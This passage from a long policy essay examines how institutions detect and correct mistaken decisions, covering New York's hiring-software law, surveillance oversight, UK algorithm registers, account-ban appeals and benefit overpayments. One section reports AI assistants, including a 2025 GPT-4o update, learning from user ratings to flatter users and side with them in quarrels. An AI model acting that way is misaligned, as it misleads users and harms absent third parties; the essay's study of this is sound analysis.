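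The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to raise her complaint with the employer it was about.

### Why waiting for complaints failed

Six months before the audit appeared, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and had received no new resources from the city when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the audit, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

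A shortage of staff is a constraint, but there would have been about as few complaints whether or not most employers obeyed the law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without meeting the requirements, but applicants can do so only if they know a tool was used. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that "job-seekers are none the wiser" because they get a rejection, silence, or another interview, and never learn why.

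Suppose 300 employers use hiring software without the required audit or notice, and each rejects 200 city residents. If 1% of those 60,000 people suspect that software was involved, 5% of that group know about the law, and 10% of those who know about it try to complain, three people will try. If a quarter of attempts reach the right office, as in the Comptroller's test, the department will probably receive one complaint or none. It would probably also receive one or none if only 30 employers were breaking the law.

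An employer that breaks the notice rule is less likely to draw a complaint about a missing audit, because applicants who don't know it uses the software have no reason to look for an audit. Complaints therefore tend to point the department toward the less serious offenders, which gave notice but skipped the audit.

Inspections avoid this problem. If the law covers 1,000 employers and the department inspects 100 at random, it should find about 30 violators if 300 are breaking the law and about three if 30 are. To draw that sample, the department needs a list of employers that use such software. It could ask the software vendors for their customers' names, since one large vendor may serve hundreds of employers. The Comptroller suggested looking for leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

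The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and technical help with reviews. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The promised changes should help people who already know that software assessed them.

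That may be changing. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more proactive department with more money and staff under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026. This description covers the department's work in general, and it is unclear whether hiring software will be a priority.

### When the decision has to stay secret

Some decisions fail if the person they concern learns of them in time to react. Police can't warn a suspect that they are about to tap her phone, and a benefits agency that told claimants which details looked suspicious would help dishonest claimants hide them.

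The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Klass v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open mail and listen to phone calls in secret. None of them could show that anyone had spied on him, and the government said nobody had. The Court heard the case anyway, because otherwise people could not challenge surveillance that was kept secret from them.

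The Court accepted that a person under secret surveillance cannot seek a remedy herself, so other people have to protect her interests through procedures with safeguards equivalent to those she has lost. In Germany, the head of a security agency had to apply in writing with reasons, and a minister could approve the surveillance for up to three months at a time. An independent three-member commission reviewed the minister's orders, normally before they took effect, and could stop them. Five members of parliament, some from the opposition, received a report at least every six months. The Court would have preferred a judge to supervise, but it found these arrangements sufficient and ruled for Germany.

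German law also required the authorities to tell people about the surveillance afterward, once they could do so without endangering its purpose. The Court accepted that in some cases this might never be possible. Its later rulings gave notification more weight. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), it said the authorities should inform people as soon as they safely can. The following year it ruled against Bulgaria, where a person would learn of surveillance only if prosecutors used the results against her or somebody leaked them.

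In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court accepted that a country can either tell people about surveillance afterward or let anyone who suspects it complain to a tribunal without having to prove it. Russia did neither in practice, since its courts expected people to prove interception they had not been told about. The United Kingdom doesn't routinely notify people, but the Court had accepted its system in 2010 because anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to a special tribunal. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception of communications, the Court added that a remedy that doesn't depend on notification may protect people better. It still found the bulk system unlawful, partly because no independent body had to authorize the interception. In 2024 the Court ruled against Poland, which offered no effective remedy to people who believed they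 were under surveillance.

People who don't suspect an error won't take a case to a tribunal, even if it is open to anyone with a suspicion. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 partly addresses this problem. If the commissioner who oversees surveillance finds a serious error, the commissioner must tell the person affected when that is in the public interest, and explain their right to go to the tribunal.

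American courts have been stricter. In 2013 the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a foreign surveillance program, because they could not show that the government would certainly intercept their calls, which only the government could have confirmed. After such a ruling, protection against improper surveillance depends almost entirely on whether the official overseers do their job.

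The reasoning in *Klass* also applies to ordinary agencies that keep some decisions secret. Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to select 5,000 claimants a year for covert fraud investigations. An independent reviewer reads a random 400 of those files and finds that 60 contain no adequate reason for suspicion. This suggests that about 750 of the 5,000 investigations should not have begun. The reviewer needs the power to stop those 60 investigations and to tell the claimants once secrecy no longer serves a purpose. She should also check how long the agency keeps other investigations secret after closing them, because officials can easily keep claiming that it is too early to notify people.

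### Public lists of government algorithms

A government can also publish a list of the software it uses and leave people to work out whether it affected them. The UK's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021 and made compulsory for central departments in 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record names the team responsible and describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how officials use its results, what risks they considered and how people can appeal.

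The list leaves out much. Police forces and local councils don't have to take part, although they make many of the decisions that people care about most. Departments can withhold records for reasons such as national security or the risk that people will game the tool. Since each department reports on itself, a missing record can mean that the department has no such tool, has an exemption or hasn't done the paperwork. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The list also covers tools, not individual decisions, so a woman whose benefit claim stalls can't look up whether a tool flagged her.

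No reported court challenge in the UK appears to have started with a record on the list. Campaigners have found tools in other ways. In 2020, a year before the list existed, the Home Office abandoned a program that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality after a migrants' charity and a legal campaign group went to court. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal assessment of a program that picked out benefit claims for fraud checks. The assessment showed that the program disproportionately selected people of some ages and nationalities. The program was not on the list at the time.

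This is weak evidence that such lists are useless, since the compulsory version is new and lawyers may consult it without saying so. But departments have the least reason to publish the records most likely to get them sued. New York City's list has the same weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could reflect fuller reporting or wider use.

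An outsider can test how complete a list of government software tools is by drawing a random sample of government software contracts and checking how many of the tools that belong on the list are there. If the sample includes 50 tools that belong on the list and only 20 of them appear, the list covers about 40%. A department could also make each record more useful by printing the record's web address on every decision letter that the tool influenced. The person receiving the letter would then learn that software was involved and could look up what it does.

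### Whether anyone reads the notices

People ignore most of the notices they already get. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Critics of notice laws reasonably expect that people will ignore most additional letters and banners too.

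Those students were given general terms of service before anything had happened to them. The GDPR's privacy policies and New York's careers pages resemble those terms, but the American letter about a background check comes when the reader has something to lose, such as when an employer has turned her down because of a criminal record she doesn't have. The criticism is therefore a good reason to send notices when a decision is made rather than when data is collected, and only for decisions with serious effects.

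The wording of a letter also affects how many people act on it. The economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax authority on letters to about 35,000 people who seemed to qualify for a tax credit but had not claimed it, even after a first reminder. About 14% of those sent a dense version of the second letter claimed the credit, compared with about 23% of those sent a simpler one.

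A notice can also help people who never read it. Hardly any applicants study New York's bias audits, but researchers and the Comptroller's staff were able to check them because they were published. If a legally required notice is missing, an inspector can identify the violation without understanding the software.

Critics also rightly warn that a company that has posted a notice may treat every applicant as having accepted the use of the software, and that a regulator may count notices instead of checking decisions. Even a notice that many people read doesn't correct the errors that nobody challenges, so someone still has to take a random sample of rejected applications and decide them again.

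An organization can find out whether its notices work by asking the people who should have received them. A month after refusing people, it could phone 200 of them at random and ask what they think happened, whether they know software was involved, and how they would challenge the decision. If only 60 can answer, about 30% know enough to appeal, even if every letter arrived. The organization can then randomly assign people one of two versions of the letter and keep the version that more people understand.

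## AI systems adjusted to user ratings and complaints

When an AI assistant refuses a request, users see the refusal on the screen and need no separate notice. They can click a thumbs-down button, email the developer or complain on social media. These reactions resemble appeals, but a successful appeal usually changes one decision, whereas a developer can use thousands of ratings and complaints to retrain the system, which changes its answers to everyone.

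Ratings and complaints miss the same errors that appeals miss. Users will probably give a good rating to a wrong answer that pleases them. A man who gets help tracking down his former partner won't report that the assistant should have refused. She never sees the conversation, so a right to report harmful content doesn't help her. In Prendergast's model, officials approve too much because they fear complaints. A developer that adjusts its software until the complaints stop can produce the same bias, even if no one involved fears complaints.

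### A filter that draws fewer complaints

Many assistants have a filter, a separate program that blocks requests it scores as dangerous. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 requests a day and should block 500 of them. When it wrongly blocks a request, 10% of the affected users complain, but nobody complains when it wrongly allows one. The developer loosens the filter twice in response.

| Setting | Wrongly refused | Complaints | Wrongly allowed | Total errors |
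|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 20 | 50 | 250 |
| Medium | 100 | 10 | 120 | 220 |
| Loose | 40 | 4 | 300 | 340 |

The first change prevents 100 wrongful refusals and lets through 70 more bad requests, so total errors fall by 30. The second prevents 60 wrongful refusals and lets through 180 more bad requests, so total errors rise by 120. Complaints fall by 50% after the first change and by 60% after the second, so a developer who tracked only complaints would think the second change had worked slightly better.

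Rightly refused users may complain too, but if 10% of them did, total complaints would still fall from 65 at the strict setting to 48 at the medium and 24 at the loose. A random sample of 1,000 allowed requests would show that more bad requests were being allowed, with about five in the sample at the strict setting, 13 at the medium and 31 at the loose.

The totals give all errors equal weight. If wrongly allowing a request does twice as much harm as wrongly refusing one, even the first change is a mistake. The second is worthwhile only if wrongly allowing a request does less than a third as much harm as wrongly refusing one, which might be true of a swear-word filter but not of a fraud filter.

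### How a ChatGPT update came to flatter its users

An assistant can also err by agreeing too readily with what a user says or does, which researchers call sycophancy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made the problem much worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

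OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

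For example, suppose a flattering answer scores two points lower than a frank one on the main signal but three points higher on user ratings. The frank answer scores higher overall as long as ratings have less than 40% of the weight. If ratings start at 30% and two changes each add six percentage points, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together raise the weight to 42% and put the flattering answer ahead.

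OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how the model would have behaved without the new ratings signal. It was more definite about the testing. Standard behavior tests looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

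The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial.

User feedback helped expose the problem after the release, when OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded that something was wrong. Some users evidently object to blatant flattery, but a milder shift toward flattery might have drawn no objections.

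OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with cases where the user stays satisfied and someone else is harmed.

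### How a slight preference can become a strong habit

Training can exaggerate what raters like. In the standard mathematical description of this kind of training, the model's odds of giving one answer instead of another change as follows:

**new odds = old odds × (odds that raters prefer that answer)^k**

The exponent k is larger when training pushes harder toward high ratings and lets the model move further from its original behavior. Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, and raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). With k = 5, the odds that the model agrees after training are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so it agrees 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes an idealized version of this training with unlimited data. It attributes the problem to the raters' preferences, not to errors in learning them, so collecting more ratings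 of the same kind would not fix it.

How much raters prefer agreement depends on who they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. In each, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap, as a share of comparisons, was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right and the assistant should have agreed.

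The results were different for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading software classed as invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points for such claims. In Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared answers for a project about differing values, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The collections differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people with a personal stake in a question, such as those who give thumbs-up ratings, are the wrong judges of whether an assistant should have disagreed with them.

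### Advice about a quarrel, rated by one side

Quarrels between two people are a clear case, because the assistant usually hears from only one of them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

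For general advice, the endorsement rate counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. The typical model gave such answers to 885 of 3,027 questions, so the 49% figure doesn't describe all the advice. The Reddit comparison avoids this problem because the researchers required a verdict each time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's behavior as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

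| Effect of the approving version, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the real-conflict experiment, those who received approving answers were 13% more inclined to use the model again. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 50% of this group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproving answers.

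The third party here is the other person, who may lose an apology she was owed. She doesn't know that the conversation took place and can't rate the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider her point of view. A developer who trained on these ratings would count the user's satisfaction but not the other person's loss.

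The experiments don't show that consulting an AI model makes people less willing to apologize than they would be on their own. Every participant got either an approving or a disapproving answer, so some of the difference may come from disapproving answers making people more apologetic. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

### Evidence that users don't want endless flattery

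In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some participants then decided alone, while others first talked to an AI model. The model offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings made more similar decisions if they had talked to the model than if they had decided alone.

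A version that the researchers instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

This is good evidence against the prediction that user ratings will push models toward ever greater flattery. It is weaker evidence about conversations in which users describe quarrels, because someone describing a fight with her sister may mainly want to hear that she was right, while a participant deciding how much to invest has a reason to want good information. The messages to the 102 models were also about the experimental decisions, not users' relationships.

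### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude, the company's assistant, what to do in their own lives. Grading software found sycophancy in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude, twice as high as when they didn't. One common fault was agreeing that the other person in a conflict was to blame after hearing only the user's account.

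In an earlier study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people were thinking, and in some conversations Claude called people it had never heard from "toxic" or "narcissistic."

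To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic created fictional conversations about relationships in which the user pushes back or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In a deliberately difficult test, the resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions.

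Anthropic acknowledges that other changes to the model may explain part of the improvement. The test may also favor new models, because Anthropic built it from conversations in which older models failed. Those conversations came from people who clicked a feedback button, so the test may miss sycophancy that nobody thought worth rating.

Replacing human raters with software removes the user's self-interest, but it doesn't guarantee frank answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using grades from software, and varied how much the software's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The stronger emphasis produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement, by about seven points.

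A developer can also check whether an assistant favors whoever is speaking by giving it both sides of the same dispute in separate conversations. Suppose testers write two accounts of each of 100 disputes, one from each person's side, and only one person can be right in each dispute. If the assistant tells both people they were right in 40 of the disputes, at least 40 of its 200 answers are wrong, and testers can know this without deciding who was at fault. The test can't catch an assistant that consistently backs the wrong person, so human judges should also decide a sample of the disputes.

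### Appeals against account bans

Developers also close the accounts of users who break their rules, and those users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest half-yearly figures. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and later updates give earlier figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
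| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from the previous six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Like any reversal rate, that share doesn't show whether the bans became less accurate.

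It also doesn't show how many of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong. If 11% were, that would be about 1.2 million, but the true number is probably much lower, since people who run networks of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could estimate the number by re-examining a random 1,000 of these bans.

Wrongful bans attract attention. On June 5, 2026, a fault at OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pingoru (2026), a site that copies companies' status updates, shows that OpenAI had identified a problem with account access by 2:20 p.m. and reported restoring access by 7:09 p.m. If a fault had instead left fraudsters' accounts open, the fraudsters would not have reported it.

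Anthropic's counts leave out accounts it should have closed but didn't. Only someone logged in to a banned account can use its appeal form, so a fraud victim can't use it to argue that Anthropic should have closed the fraudster's account. The counts also leave out requests that Claude wrongly refused or wrongly answered.

OpenAI publishes less in an accessible form. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 2026 totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. Complaint figures for European users are in separate spreadsheets, and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts some warnings as suspensions. That makes it hard to compare the two developers.

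In its European report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that human raters periodically check the results of its automated moderation, which could reveal both harmless material it wrongly flagged and harmful material it missed. OpenAI also reported that a new version of its moderation software had improved by 42% on an internal test, but outsiders can't tell from that figure how much harmful material the software still misses.

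A developer could estimate how many violators remain by checking a random sample of open accounts. If ten accounts in a sample of 2,000 had seriously broken the rules, a service with 100 million accounts would have about 500,000 violators. It would be a serious intrusion for staff to read randomly chosen private conversations, but Anthropic's studies of Claude used software to classify conversations without showing staff the text. Someone would still have to check the software's accuracy on conversations that staff are allowed to read. Conversations that users share through the feedback button would be a poor choice for this check, because people using Claude to commit fraud are unlikely to share theirs.

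## Deciding which favorable mistakes to undo

An organization that checks a sample of its grants, loans or open accounts will find some that it should have refused. Some people would say it should let those decisions stand. On this view, appeals exist to protect individuals from powerful institutions, not to make every decision accurate, so it is right that the individual can appeal and the institution can't.

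### Why a mistaken acquittal stands

Criminal law goes furthest in letting favorable mistakes stand. Prosecutors in Michigan accused Lamar Evans of burning down an unoccupied house. Partway through the trial, the judge acquitted him because they hadn't proved that the building wasn't a dwelling. The offense didn't require that proof, but the state's model jury instructions wrongly included it as a requirement. The US Supreme Court agreed in *Evans v. Michigan* (2013) that the acquittal was a mistake, but ruled that it was final.

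The Court reasoned that the government might use its far greater resources to wear down a defendant through repeated trials until a jury convicted even an innocent one, and that people should be able to get on with their lives after an acquittal. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules double jeopardy applies even after judicial mistake* (2013), Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, replied that the rule against double jeopardy should stop the state from having several attempts at a conviction, but here it had never had one fair attempt. The Court still upholds the rule, and in *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024) it unanimously upheld a jury's acquittal that contradicted the same jury's other verdicts.

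The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". The full passage shows that he was advising caution about circumstantial evidence of serious crimes (O'Toole 2015, *Investigate quote?*). *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that the principle became prominent largely because death was then the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history gives no compelling reason to keep it.

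### How far the argument carries over

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure of guilt. By the same arithmetic, if wrongly denying a benefit were ten times as bad as wrongly granting it, an agency should pay anyone with more than about a 9% chance of qualifying, which few taxpayers would accept. A two-to-one ratio would put the threshold at about 33%, which is easier to defend when a refusal could leave somebody without money for rent.

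The argument for finality applies better to benefits decisions. A benefits agency also has more lawyers and time than the people it pays, and they also plan their lives around its decisions. But unlike an acquittal, which ends the matter, a mistaken monthly benefit adds to the total cost every month. The agency can stop future payments without holding anyone responsible for past ones.

Licenses are different because a mistake can endanger strangers. Few people would rather let ten unfit pilots fly than ground one fit pilot. A borrower has to repay a loan in any case, so a bank that misread her payslip can usually keep to the agreed schedule and bear the extra risk itself. If she can't afford the loan, the mistake wasn't in her favor, and she may need lower payments.

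Even the strongest case for finality is only a reason not to reopen a decision, and institutions can still find out whether the decision was wrong. Michigan could correct its jury instructions without retrying Evans. Courts could read a sample of acquittals without retrying any defendant, which would also help correct the misleading picture of trials that Stith described. An agency can count its wrong grants and retrain its officials without reopening any recipient's case.

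### What a $30,000 mistake costs

Mashaw calculated how much more the government could justify spending to decide disability claims correctly, then explained what was wrong with the calculation. In 1980 the average US disability claim was worth about $30,000, and the government spent less than $500 deciding it. If every mistake wasted $30,000, deciding an extra 1% of claims correctly would be worth $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on each decision.

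Wrongly granting a $30,000 claim costs the program $30,000, but preventing the wrongful denial of a $30,000 claim doesn't save the program that much, because the agency then has to pay the claim. In both cases, the money only changes hands. The size of the check doesn't measure the loss, which comes from leaving the money where it does less good.

Mashaw drew a curve instead. Its height shows the good that a payment does minus its cost to society, including the work the claimant stops doing and taxpayers' unhappiness about supporting her. The curve rises with the severity of the disability and crosses zero at the legal standard. The loss from a mistake is the distance between the curve and zero. With invented scores, it might look like this:

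| Claimant | Net benefit of paying | Right decision | Loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a permanent coma | +100 | Grant | 100 |
| Barely meets the standard | +5 | Grant | 5 |
| Barely misses the standard | −5 | Deny | 5 |
| Champion athlete | −60 | Deny | 60 |

All four claims are worth $30,000, but refusing the woman in the coma does as much harm as 20 borderline mistakes. Borderline mistakes are also harder to identify, so Mashaw thought it sensible for reviewers of judges' decisions to concentrate on clear errors. He added that people lose faith in a program if similar claimants get different decisions, so borderline mistakes do more harm together than they seem to do individually.

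The curve has no natural unit, as Mashaw admitted, and reasonable people would choose different scores. It is still useful for deciding which mistakes to undo. Taking back a flagrantly wrong grant is more likely to be worthwhile than taking back a borderline one, where the reviewer may well be wrong and the gain is small even if she is right.

### Leaving, correcting or recovering

Suppose an agency pays a man $500 a month and discovers after two years that he never qualified.

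| Choice | The $12,000 already paid | Future payments |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision alone | He keeps it | Continue |
| Correct it from now on | He keeps it | Stop |
| Recover the money | He owes it | Stop |

Correcting the decision only from now on is usually the best starting point. This stops further loss to taxpayers without making the recipient repay money he has already spent. He may still have given up a job or signed a lease because he expected the payments to continue, so the agency should give him time to adjust.

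Recovery is harder to justify. By Mashaw's reasoning, taking back the $12,000 moves money from the man to taxpayers without restoring any work he gave up, and the money probably matters more to him than to them. The main arguments for recovering it are that people shouldn't profit from hiding facts and that others should have a reason to report honestly. Both arguments are strong if he concealed his savings, weak if he reported them and an official misread the form, and somewhere in between if he should have noticed that the payment was double what his award letter promised.

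The recipient's case for keeping a benefit generally grows stronger with time. Five years after a mistaken payment, he has probably spent the money and thrown away his records, and the agency has had more chances to notice its mistake. Harm to other people can outweigh these considerations. If the agency mistakenly granted a license to drive a school bus, it should suspend the license promptly, even if the driver was not at fault. If it gave a family a place in public housing that another family needed more, it might let the first family stay and offer the second the next vacancy.

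An agency can avoid much of the problem by checking grants before it pays them. In Mashaw's example of 100,000 claims a year, checking before payment prevents 1,000 more mistakes than checking afterward. If each mistake would have lasted 60 months, the earlier check prevents 60,000 months of wrong payments. Holding up 5% of claims for three months causes at most 15,000 months of delay, so a month of delay would have to be more than four times as bad as a month of wrong payment for the earlier check to do more harm than good. Mashaw suspected that the agency checked later because it didn't want to delay people who had already waited for a hearing.

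### Two American rules

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) generally corrects its own mistakes only for future payments. Veterans don't have to repay money that its staff overpaid them through an error of judgment or law, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Handling Administrative Errors at the Chicago VA Regional Benefits Office in Illinois* (2021). They lose this protection if they were at fault, committed fraud, or knew or should have known they weren't entitled to the money.

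For example, VA might pay a veteran $2,973.86 for a month at a 100% disability rating when the correct rating was 80%, which pays $1,587.25. If the mistake was VA's and he had no reason to suspect it, he keeps the difference of $1,386.61. VA can still lower his future payments, but it must normally give him 60 days to submit evidence against the change.

Social Security also protects people who receive awards by mistake, but differently. The Social Security Administration's *Erroneous Payment or Notice After an Administrative Law Judge Decision* (2023), part of its staff manual, covers cases in which a judge awards benefits for a period that has ended and the payment office mistakenly sets up continuing payments. Under the manual, even a mistaken award notice or payment creates "a substantive right" on which the recipient can rely.

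If staff find the mistake before the time limit for reopening the case, they must notify the recipient and wait 15 days for her reply before stopping payments. They then send a second notice explaining the reasons, how to appeal and, if she owes money, how to ask for a waiver. If the time limit has passed, they refer her case for a review of whether her disability continues, instead of correcting the mistake.

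The VA rule better protects money people have already received, while Social Security's time limit gives some protection to future payments. VA's 60 days are also more realistic than 15 for someone who needs a doctor's letter.

### How Carer's Allowance turned small mistakes into large debts

In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions generally recovers overpayments of Carer's Allowance unless its own officials caused them. The allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. Carers can also have a job, but they lose the whole allowance for any week in which they earn even a penny over the limit. Lanyon (2026), in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, calculates that a carer whose weekly earnings rise from £204 to £204.01 gains 52p a year in wages but loses £4,495.40 in allowance.

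The tax authority alerts DWP when a carer's earnings look too high. A carer just over the limit owes about £350 if DWP acts on the alert after four weeks and, at the same rate, about £13,500 if it acts after three years. DWP examined only about half of the alerts from 2019 to 2024, according to *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025). Even so, DWP found that one in five claimants with paid work had been earning too much. It identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000 in 2023–24 alone.

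Many of these carers had uneven wages. Suppose the weekly limit was £196, and a carer earned £150 a week for three weeks and £250 every fourth week. Her average was £175, and the regulations allowed officials to use an average. But in 2020 DWP gave its staff unpublished guidance that made averaging almost impossible, which Sayce found inconsistent with the regulations. Under that guidance the carer would lose every fourth week's allowance, or about £1,080 a year. DWP treated such overpayments as the carers' mistakes and often added a £50 penalty.

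Sayce distinguished carers who "could not" comply with the rules from those who "did not". She recommended that DWP treat overpayments caused by unclear rules on averaging or work expenses as official errors, stop collecting them and refund what carers had repaid. She rejected the objection that this would encourage others to break the rules, because people can't be deterred from breaking a rule they have no way of understanding. Carers who turned down shifts to stay under the limit gain nothing when DWP collects debts that other carers shouldn't owe, even though the recommendation might seem unfair to them.

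Sayce did not think DWP's slowness was enough reason to cancel a debt, since carers still had a duty to report their earnings. More than 100 organizations had asked the government to write off large debts that an earlier warning would have prevented. The duty to report explains why a carer who ignored clear rules should owe something, but not why she should owe three years' allowance when DWP had the information within weeks. DWP could instead recover only what she would have owed if it had acted on that information promptly.

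Delay also meant that evidence was lost, because DWP deleted documents after 24 months, or 14 months under an earlier policy, but could review a carer's earnings over six years. Some carers said they had reported a pay rise but couldn't prove it. Sayce recommended believing them unless DWP could show otherwise. This would help some dishonest people, but DWP was responsible for keeping the records.

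Some debts were mostly offset by money DWP owed the carer. About 70% of people receiving Carer's Allowance also claimed a means-tested benefit, usually Universal Credit, which DWP reduces by £1 for every £1 of the allowance. If DWP overpaid a carer on Universal Credit £1,000 of the allowance, it had probably underpaid her a similar amount of Universal Credit. Yet it could demand the £1,000 without paying her the arrears, because its two systems didn't exchange the information.

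### The government's response

The *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations in full or in part. The government agreed that its guidance on averaging had been wrong from 2015 to 2025. It promised to reassess individual cases instead of canceling debts in bulk. It excluded disputes about work expenses from the reassessment because it didn't accept that those rules were unclear. It said automatic corrections between Carer's Allowance and Universal Credit would begin in 2027–28 at the earliest.

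The reassessment began in April 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). DWP expects to review more than 200,000 cases over three years and to reduce, cancel or refund debts for about 25,000 carers. It has £75 million for the work.

Canceling every debt would have been faster but less accurate. From 2019–20 to 2024–25, DWP tried to collect almost £300 million from nearly 180,000 people whose earnings had exceeded the limit. Some of them had failed to report a new job. But if DWP spent the whole £75 million on administration, each review would cost about £375, and writing off smaller debts without a review would save money.

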